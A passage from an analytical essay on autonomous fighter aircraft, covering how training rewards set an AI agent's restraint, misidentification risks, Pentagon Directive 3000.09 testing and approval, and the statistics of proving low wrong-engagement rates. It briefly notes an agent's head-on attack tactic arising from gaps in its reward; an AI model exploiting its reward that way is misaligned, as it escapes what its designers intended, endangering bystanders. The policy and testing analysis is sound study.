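or, put another way, when the odds that the contact is hostile exceed *W*/*M*. In the example, the odds after a flag are 5 to 1, so firing would be reasonable only if a wrong shot were less than five times as bad as a missed one.

Shooting at the wrong aircraft will often be far worse than letting an enemy past. A wrong shot at an airliner could kill hundreds of people, while an enemy that gets past one fighter may still meet another fighter or a missile battery further on. The Office of Technology Assessment uses this reasoning to explain why fighters defending a large area treat an unknown aircraft as possibly friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

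By contrast, a navy defending an aircraft carrier during hostilities presumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile until it is shown to be friendly, or at least not a threat, because one attacker that gets through may disable the carrier. Rules against friendly fire can also become so strict that the extra losses to the enemy outnumber the friendly lives they save.

A pilot under threat may fire early to stay alive, but an uncrewed jet can wait for better evidence without putting a pilot of its own at risk. That seems a good reason to require more certainty before an uncrewed jet fires than before a crewed fighter does, except when the uncrewed jet is protecting people, such as a pilot flying next to it.

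### Restraint has to be in the training

Designers can teach an agent to hold fire, but only if they include it in the training. The penalty they choose for hitting the wrong target then sets how careful the agent is. Suppose the reward is 1 point for shooting down an enemy, 0 for holding fire, and minus 5 for hitting anything else. An agent that learned this perfectly would fire whenever the odds that a target was hostile were better than 5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it would hold fire until the odds were better than 1,000 to 1.

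The penalty has no effect if every other aircraft in the simulator is an enemy, because nothing can trigger it. AlphaDogfight's head-on attacks also came from what the reward did and didn't penalize.

Military simulation and training for people have had the same gap. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment found that most computer models of combat gave both sides perfect information and left out friendly fire. After the Gulf War, the US Army began putting stray friendly vehicles into exercises so that soldiers could practise not shooting.

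Flying skill is only one of the reasons air forces trust human pilots with weapons. A new pilot already knows that airliners carry passengers, and then trains to identify aircraft and apply the rules of engagement. An agent trained only on dogfights has learned nothing comparable.

### Familiar physics, unfamiliar skies

Skill at flying should carry over to new places fairly well, because the aerodynamics of an F-16 are the same over California as over the Persian Gulf. But the evidence used to identify aircraft changes from one war to the next. Allies and enemies may fly different types of aircraft, airliners may take new routes, and friendly pilots may have different reasons for switching off their transponders. A program that had learned to recognise airliners by their engines could mistake a C-17 military transport for an airliner, because it has the engines of a Boeing 757.

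Javorsek warns testers to "allow for, and even anticipate, simulation/reality mismatch". A small mismatch may make the aircraft drift slightly wide in a turn and then correct itself, but in identification it may produce a wrong label with nothing to prompt a correction. He also says that agents that learn the whole task by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, offer "very little explainability". Engineers may therefore struggle to find out which features such an agent relies on before it meets a case where those features mislead it. He considers hybrid designs that include written rules more explainable.

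### Where identification is easier

Defenders of the inference can reply that targets are sometimes easy to identify. In a zone known to hold only enemy aircraft, software doesn't have to tell enemies from others. An incoming missile may be recognizable by its speed and path, and waiting to fire could mean losing a ship. In such cases, the software mostly has to reach a good firing position and shoot at the right moment, and mock combat provides some evidence of whether it can.

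The arithmetic supports this reply. If 950 of the 1,000 contacts are hostile, the same software, with the same 95% and 1% rates, will on average flag 902.5 enemies correctly and make 0.5 wrong engagements, or about one wrong shot in 1,800. The share of wrong shots falls only because fewer of the contacts are friendly or civilian. If the zone truly held only enemies, the software could not shoot a friendly or civilian aircraft.

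Armed forces already use such zones. The Office of Technology Assessment describes areas assigned to surface-to-air missiles, where commanders ban friendly aircraft so that missile crews can treat anything that enters as hostile. Friendly aircraft cross these areas through undefended corridors, which commanders have to move often because the enemy can find them by watching the traffic.

The reply assumes that the zone is clear and stays clear. Somebody has to keep airliners and friendly jets out, and the software needs the current boundaries and corridors. During the 1991 war, friendly aircraft violated the US Army's air-defence areas many times. Patriot missile batteries, which were under standing orders not to fire at aircraft, shot none of them down. Software that treated every entrant as hostile could have caused a disaster. In such a zone, identification depends largely on the commander's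 judgement that only enemies are there, and accurate software can't make up for a mistake in that judgement.

For incoming missiles, the reply holds only if the defender can tell that the object is a missile. Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the American ships. The jet's two crew members ejected before the cruiser's missile hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

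The Navy's investigation found several failures at once. The cruiser's IFF system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that should have shared the positions of friendly aircraft was also unreliable. The ship had reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired, and the surveillance plane overhead also had radar trouble. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was not confined to the Gettysburg.

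People made this decision, and Task & Purpose reports that the investigation called the captain's choice to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Software would not necessarily have done better with the same information. The cruiser received no usable friendly reply from the jets, which were flying towards the ships during an attack. To hold fire, a program would have needed data showing that the cruiser's IFF had failed or that the carrier's jets were on their way back.

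## What must be shown before such a weapon is approved?

US policy does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets and fire, although many people believe it does. The Air Force has promised that a human operator will make every release decision for its CCA, but that promise covers only one programme. Directive 3000.09 sets the rule for the whole Pentagon. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the 2012 edition neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 edition didn't change that. An official said at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

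The Department of Defense directive permits such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and the judgement apparently need not come at the moment of firing. Officials who review a new weapon look for human judgement in both the planning and the use of it. A commander who sends an aircraft to a patrol area with permission to attack enemy bombers there may therefore have exercised enough judgement before take-off. So software that makes the decision to fire can be approved if the evidence is good enough and the right officials sign.

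### What the tests have to cover

Every weapon under the directive has to go through verification, validation and realistic testing, however the Pentagon buys it. This includes semi-autonomous weapons, so the CCA needs such testing even if a human orders every shot.

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Such an opponent watches what the software does and changes tactics. If the software never shoots at anything on an airline route, an enemy pilot may start flying along one. The public trials fall well short of this standard. The human pilot who flew against the X-62A could adapt to its manoeuvres, but no public account describes that pilot trying to pass for a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

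An engagement must also stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, the software must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander allows attacks in an area of sea for forty minutes, and an enemy jet crosses the edge just as the uncrewed aircraft is about to fire. The software must break off or ask an operator, and if the enemy is jamming the aircraft's radio, it can only break off. After launch, it may be too late to do either. Testers would need to check that the software allows for the missile's flight time and holds fire if the target could leave the area before the missile arrives.

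Limits like these help keep a weapon in the operating conditions it was tested in. If its software was tested against the air traffic over one stretch of sea, it will probably meet similar traffic as long as it stays there. But a boundary in the software doesn't keep an airliner out of that area.

The tests must also show that the weapon is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Failure is defined broadly, with causes that include software errors, poor communications, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A manufacturer therefore could not excuse a wrong engagement by saying that the enemy had fooled the sensor. A realistic test should include several such failures at once, as happened aboard the USS Gettysburg.

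Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures. The technology must also be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it. Javorsek warned that agents that learn their whole task by deep reinforcement learning are hard to explain, so this requirement could be a serious obstacle for them. However, the directive requires only what is "appropriate" given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

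### Testing the next version

After a weapon's initial operational test, its owners must keep collecting data. They must also test any further change, including a new version of approved software, to make sure it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. The directive calls for automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible.

It describes part of this retesting in terms of operating states. An operating state is a variable, or a set of variables, that reflects the system's status. A combat aircraft's states might include searching, tracking and cleared to fire. A "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move between states. If an update let the aircraft go from tracking to firing without an operator's clearance, the matrix would change, and the whole system might need a new operational test.

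This works well for conventional software, in which engineers write down the states and the rules for moving between them, but less well for a learned agent. Retraining an agent on new data could change which aircraft it labels as hostile without changing any state or transition. The general duty to test changes would cover that case, but only if the testers treat correct identification as a critical safety feature. The X-62A team constantly rewrote its software. That was reasonable for an experiment with a safety pilot on board, but such frequent changes would be hard to combine with a thorough retest of each version.

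Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the directive also requires tests to demonstrate that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If an enemy changes its jamming every week and a full retest takes three months, commanders will have to choose between old software that the enemy can fool and new software that nobody has fully tested, and the directive has no rule for that choice.

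### Who has to sign, and when

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", although outsiders have little information with which to judge that.

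The first review mostly covers design and plans. Officials verify that the weapon can stay within its time and area limits, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the test plans are rigorous enough given the damage a wrong engagement could do. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions, operators must have adequate training, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

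Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but still need the testing. The table shows how the exemptions, on a plain reading, would apply to an uncrewed jet such as the CCA.

| What the software may do | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Time the shot at an aircraft that the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the jet also has an autonomous mode |
| Shoot down missiles in a sudden attack on the crewed fighter it escorts, with an operator able to intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
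| Shoot down missiles aimed at the uncrewed jet itself, with an operator able to intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Attack any enemy fighter in a patrol area, with an operator able to intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Attack any enemy fighter in a patrol area without supervision | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The semi-autonomous exemption covers only weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A CCA built with a mode for choosing its own targets would need senior review even if that mode were switched off, as long as the mode was meant for use. The exemption depends on intent, and the same software might be able to choose targets without anyone having planned to let it.

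The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter even more for air combat. It covers supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, to protect uncrewed vehicles deployed on operations. A missile is clearly materiel, but an enemy fighter is equipment with a pilot inside, and the directive leaves the definition to a separate dictionary of military terms. If officials counted crewed aircraft as materiel, a CCA would not need senior review even if its software could choose, with an operator watching, to shoot down a fighter that threatened it, though it isn't clear that anyone intended this.

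The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate sections that require testing and legal review, so those requirements still seem to apply. But without the senior review, fewer people outside the programme would check whether the testing was adequate.

### An overdue update

The 2023 text may soon change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026), but it doesn't appear to have come out by early December, about three months after the deadline. The White House memorandum also ordered a classified annex in the same period, so some of the new rules for military AI may stay secret.

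The order doesn't make clear whether the update should be looser or stricter. It refers to the memorandum's general policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability here means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An uncrewed fighter could meet that definition in flight but fail it a minute after launching a missile, so an update that requires controllability would have to specify when corrective action must be possible.

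The update might also change which weapons need review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Even a small change to the definition of target selection could move a weapon from one row of the table to another.

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future AI that initiates actions, but it can't be used to approve a weapon, because doctrine only guides commanders in how to fight. The directive requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write joint doctrine that complies with it, so such weapons would still need testing and, unless exempt, senior review. The doctrine is better evidence of what the military wants to be able to do than of what it is allowed to do now.

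### The case for speed

In his memorandum, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors continue to field autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. On this view, slow approval also does harm, because troops go without a weapon that would have protected them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. When tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews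 within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

Much of this is sensible. Repeating an identical safety review in another service takes time and produces no new information. Considering the harm caused by delay is also sound in principle, and it resembles weighing a missed enemy against a wrong shot. But the balance is different for fighters. A soldier under attack from a small drone may have no other protection, and the weapon is usually aimed at another drone. A long-range air-to-air missile may destroy an airliner full of passengers, and an air force can still have a pilot make the release decision until software can make it safely. The memo doesn't cover fighters, and nothing in it suggests that Hegseth meant it to.

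Hegseth has set up Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command for the military's uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders want the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they promised in an October letter that "Evidence will decide outcomes" and named "competitions, exercises and combat performance" as the evidence.

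Those are good sources of evidence about whether a weapon hits its targets and survives, but much poorer evidence of whether it holds fire when it should. A competition tests such restraint only if its organisers include friendly and civilian aircraft and penalise attacks on them. Combat involves real bystanders, but it reveals wrong engagements only after they have happened, and some may never come to light. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments but includes prototypes that the military makes available for operational use. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review therefore needs its second approval, or a waiver, before its combat performance can be used as evidence.

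### The case for caution

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise. That criticism would apply even if the Pentagon followed every rule in the directive.

A more practical worry is that the Pentagon may not follow its own rules. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with a Pentagon plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the plan's progress. Of the plan's 64 efforts, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).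 The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

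A careful team should find risks, so the six are not bad news in themselves. The three are more troubling, because a weapon that needs senior approval must have a monitoring regime in place before it enters service. But ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the tenets come from a memo and are not rules. The survey supports doubts about the Pentagon's general capacity to oversee AI, but it provides little evidence about the testing of combat aircraft.

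The cases for speed and caution conflict less than they seem to. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that people should regard responsible AI as "the same as operationally effective AI", since good testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. Advocates of speed could accept that and still want faster tests. They disagree with the cautious side mainly about what to do when the tests are unfinished. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth favours interim approval when early results look good. For a weapon that chooses among aircraft, those results would have to include enough non-hostile contacts to measure rare mistakes, and early tests rarely include that many.

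### Who does the testing

The Pentagon divides tests into two kinds. In developmental testing, which is mostly verification, engineers find out during design whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, which is mostly validation, military users find out whether it works for them in realistic conditions.

Under the directive, the military departments run developmental and operational tests on their own weapons, with oversight from Pentagon offices. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the standards and metrics for developmental testing, with particular attention to unintended engagements. DOT&E, the operational test office, oversees the standards for realistic operational tests. For the largest programmes and others it oversees, it also approves the test plans and evaluates whether the testing was rigorous enough. The Pentagon's chief AI office issues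 guidance on testing the AI itself.

DOT&E's director is not among the officials who approve an autonomous weapon for fielding. The office has a seat on the working group that supports those officials, so its findings can reach them. But the officials may approve a weapon that its testers doubt, so approval does not prove that a weapon passed its tests. This arrangement is defensible because someone has to weigh the risk of a wrong shot against the need for the weapon, and testers are no better placed to do that than anyone else.

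The arrangement may also change. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate text contained the provision when that article appeared, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* later described support for it as tenuous. According to Vincent, Project Agincourt's leaders wrote that the Defense Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

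A command that runs its own tests could try new software against realistic opponents much sooner, with the people who will use it. But the same commander would have a conflict of interest, because he or she would want the weapon, pay for it and judge the results. This conflict is not entirely new, since the military departments already test their own weapons. How serious it became would depend largely on whether DOT&E kept the power to approve the new command's test plans and had enough people to use that power.

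### International law and the UN talks

Other countries face a looser version of the same duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own method and need not publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own directive requires legal reviews that cover international law, particularly the law of war.

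When software chooses the targets, legal review of the weapon depends on test evidence. Lawyers can get a fair idea of where a bomb will land from its specification, but they can't learn from a specification how often a program will mistake an airliner for a bomber. If the tests never measured that error rate, the lawyers can only rely on the designers' word or approve the weapon on conditions, such as a human selecting each target.

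Countries at the November 2026 review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons put off deciding on a common rule. They agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributes the weak wording to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". The states will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any one of them can block it.

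Government experts did at least get a mandate to develop a text and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would require tests, because almost any learned program is predictable in some conditions and unpredictable in others. States, which so far haven't agreed even to negotiate, would have to agree on how much error makes a weapon unpredictable.

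### A standard without a number

The American directive also sets no acceptable rate of wrong engagements, and it does not specify how sure the testers must be that the true rate is that low. Its tests must give "sufficient confidence", and its reviewers look for "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement".

It does require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Such thresholds may exist in classified or unpublished documents for particular programmes. The June memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, or by early October, to be published only "where appropriate". Those methods could help measure error rates, but someone would still have to decide how high a rate is acceptable.

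There are good reasons not to set a single figure in a directive that covers everything from ship defences to fighter aircraft, since holding fire does far more harm in some of those cases than in others. Even for one jet, a limit on the share of shots that are wrong would be a poor standard by itself. In the earlier example, the same software would fail a limit of one wrong shot in 1,000 where most contacts were harmless and meet it where most were hostile.

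A usable requirement for a particular jet would therefore include several numbers. It would limit how often the software may flag a non-hostile aircraft and how often it may miss a hostile one. It would also state the mix of traffic and the countermeasures for which those limits hold, and how much confidence the tests must give. Officials should set these figures before testing starts. Otherwise, "acceptable" can easily come to mean whatever the weapon achieved, especially when a command has a deadline to meet.

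## How many trials would establish a low enough error rate?

Suppose officials did set such figures for one jet. Its software may flag at most 1 in 20,000 non-hostile aircraft as hostile, the rate needed in the earlier example to keep wrong shots to one in 1,000, and the officials want 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Testers would need about 60,000 trials, each with a non-hostile aircraft, even if the software flagged none of them as hostile.

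### What a clean run shows

If software fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and one trial has no influence on the next, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers can work out the failure rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate the clean run would be less likely, so they can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. For more than a few dozen trials, *p* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

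If all 27 intercepts in HAVE HEAT succeeded and no other attempts failed, the agent's failure rate is below about 10.5%, with 95% confidence. An agent that failed one intercept in ten would still complete 27 in a row about 6% of the time.

It takes about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the software attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 aircraft that aren't hostile, whereas 59 are enough to show that it misses fewer than 5% of hostile aircraft. A programme that split its trials evenly between the two would therefore waste most of its trials against hostile aircraft.

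Allowing one failure raises the number of trials required from 3.0/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, or 4,700 trials for 1 in 1,000 and 95,000 for 1 in 20,000. Testers have to decide before the test whether to allow that failure. If they plan for none and lengthen the test only when one occurs, software whose true error rate is exactly *p* has a nearly 8% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

Good software can also fail such a test. Software with a true error rate of 1 in 40,000, half the allowed rate, would get through 60,000 trials without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Its true error rate would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million for it to have a 95% chance of passing.

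### What counts as a trial

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, match the conditions in which the weapon will be used, and all test the same software. All three requirements are hard to meet in air combat.

The 27 intercepts took place on only eight flights. Intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the sensor's condition and probably the crew in the other jet. If the intercepts on each flight all succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to eight trials, and the bound would rise from 10.5% to 31%. The right figure is probably in between.

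Testers could easily make the opposite mistake and count too many trials. Software that reclassifies a contact ten times a second makes 600 classifications a minute, all of the same aircraft from nearly the same angle. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a driverless car's safety monitor as a trial, but they concede that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. For a fighter, it seems more sensible to count each encounter with one aircraft as a trial.

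An even bigger problem is that test conditions may not match combat. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, so engineers can't calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. In combat, the enemy also chooses some of the conditions. If a certain kind of jamming makes the software mistake friendly jets for hostile ones, the enemy will use it as often as possible, and a mistake that was rare in testing will become common. So 60,000 error-free trials over California without that kind of jamming would establish a low error rate only for those conditions.

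The software also has to stay the same, whereas the X-62A's engineers kept rewriting theirs.

Even a good set of trials is of little use if testers record only whether each decision was right or wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the software would be right about 98.8% of them, but one in six of its shots would be wrong. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log counts false alarms and misses together, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

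Test organisers know who is flying every aircraft, but once the AI is in service, its correct decisions are difficult to tell from its errors. When an aircraft flies away unharmed, the air force may never learn whether it was an enemy.

### The limits of testing alone

Engineers faced this problem in civil aviation decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

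The two NASA researchers also tried to shorten the test by extrapolation. In an earlier experiment, programmers had fixed six bugs in a program one after another, which cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. If that trend continued, the program would meet the goal after 23 fixes, but it would have to run for about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug alone to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They calculate that someone who knows only how long a program has run without failure should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. By that reasoning, 27 successful intercepts without a failure justify even odds of roughly 27 more. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing, an observer must have more or less believed in the million before testing began.

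Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. But crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an acceptable rate.

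These results don't rule out testing for an error rate of 1 in 20,000. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for rates below one failure per ten million hours. Suppose a jet examines 20 non-hostile aircraft an hour. At an error rate of 1 in 20,000, it would wrongly flag one every 1,000 flying hours, which is on their border between low and moderate reliability.

Even so, the figure is demanding. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers following the guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. But the figure may not be demanding enough, because fifty such jets flying 20 hours a week each would wrongly flag an aircraft every week. If the public expected the airliner standard of one catastrophe in a billion hours, each jet could wrongly flag only 1 in 20 billion non-hostile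 aircraft, and no test could come close to showing that it met that limit.

Requiring two checks to agree before the software flags an aircraft could reduce the number of trials needed, but this depends on the checks making independent errors. If they do, and each wrongly flags 0.7% of non-hostile aircraft, both will be wrong about 1 time in 20,000. About 420 error-free trials would show that one check meets the 0.7% rate. But if the checks tend to fail on the same aircraft, both could be wrong in as many as 0.7% of cases. The only direct way to show that the pair achieves 1 in 20,000 is to test them together about 60,000 times.

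Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

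### Letting earlier evidence count

The zero-failure formula leaves out what testers knew before the first trial. Bayesian statistics lets them include it by assigning a starting probability to each possible failure rate and revising those probabilities as results come in. But when failures are rare, trials provide so little data that the starting probabilities can largely determine the result, and nobody can justify one for every possible failure rate.

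Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only a probability θ (say 90%) that the failure rate is no worse than an engineering goal ε. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence. With no failures, the worst case puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above *p*, the rate that the testers want to rule out. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the true rate is no worse than *p* is then at least

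θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to RAND's example, with the goal that the cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

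The same formula gives the figures below for a fighter's software, again with a goal 100 times better than the limit and a final confidence of 95%.

| Limit on the error rate | No prior belief, no failures | No prior belief, one failure | 90% sure beforehand, no failures | 10% sure beforehand, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 750 | 5,200 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 95,000 | 15,000 | 104,000 |

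An assessor who started out 50% sure would need about as many trials as the ordinary formula requires. The method therefore saves trials only for people who already have good reason to trust the software.

To cut the number of trials from 60,000 to 15,000, an assessor would have to be 90% sure in advance that the software wrongly flags no more than 1 aircraft in 2 million. A developer's record of success could help justify that confidence, but it would have to be long. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts out ignorant and sees *n* successes in *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. No developer has fielded eight such programs for fighters, and checking whether each had met the goal would have taken an enormous number of trials.

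Zhao and colleagues think the best source of prior confidence is a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional means. They admit that nobody knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety people want from driverless cars. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same is surely true of software that learns to identify aircraft.

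A failure also adds more to the required testing when the assessor's prior belief is strong. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles for the assessor who was 90% sure, compared with 1.15 billion for one who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely. A death would be very surprising if the cars met such a strict goal, so it is strong evidence that they don't.

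### Choosing the trials

Testers can also learn more from each trial by planning its conditions, a practice called experimental design. Suppose they want to test seven conditions with two settings each, such as clear or cloudy skies, jamming or none, and a high or low target. Trying every combination would take 128 flights. A well-chosen set of eight flights can include each setting four times and every pair of settings from different conditions twice, so each flight provides information about all seven conditions.

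This works well for large effects on things engineers can measure on every flight. If cloud halves the range at which an infrared sensor detects a jet, eight flights may well reveal it. But they can't separate the effect of one condition from that of several others acting together, and a combination of faults led the USS Gettysburg to fire on friendly jets. Eight flights also can't reveal an error that happens once in 20,000 encounters.

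Testers could try to estimate the rate of rare errors from near misses, by recording how close the software came to flagging each non-hostile aircraft as hostile. Engineers use a similar method when they test a bridge by loading it beyond its normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the method works for software, where a small change in input can cause a sudden change in output. A classifier that identifies an airliner correctly by a wide margin from one angle may misidentify it with high confidence from a slightly different one.

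Concentrating the trials on hard cases is more promising. Suppose that 1% of the non-hostile aircraft in a war are friendly jets whose transponders don't reply, and that the software makes mistakes only with those. It can then wrongly flag 1 in 200 of them as hostile and still meet the overall limit of 1 in 20,000. Showing that would take about 600 trials with these jets without an error, instead of 60,000 with ordinary traffic.

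The smaller number of trials depends on both assumptions. If jamming silences 10% of the friendly and civilian aircraft, the software must flag no more than 1 in 2,000 of those silent aircraft, and the test needs to grow to 6,000 trials. The claim that the software never makes mistakes with the other 99% needs separate evidence. A simple rule that blocks any shot at an aircraft that answers the coded query might provide much of that evidence, though airliners don't carry the military codes.

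### When the software changes

A driverless car company can at least hope that its cars improve steadily. Statistical models can track that trend, but Zhao and colleagues warn that they can't establish that the latest version is reliable. An update might make the software far worse, and the models wouldn't reflect this until the software failed. Littlewood and Strigini write that the potential harm from a bad fix is "unbounded", and that engineers can gain confidence in a fix only by running the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

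Strictly, each software update resets the count of clean trials to zero. Even then, a team can pass by chance if it changes the software after every failure and starts a new run of 60,000 trials. If the changes don't help and the true error rate stays at 1 in 20,000, each run has a 5% chance of finishing without an error, and the team has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

Throwing away all the old evidence would often be wasteful, though. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to cases where an assessor has good reason to think a change has not made things worse. Its example is a car that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer. According to the paper, safety standards don't specify how much such a judgement should count.

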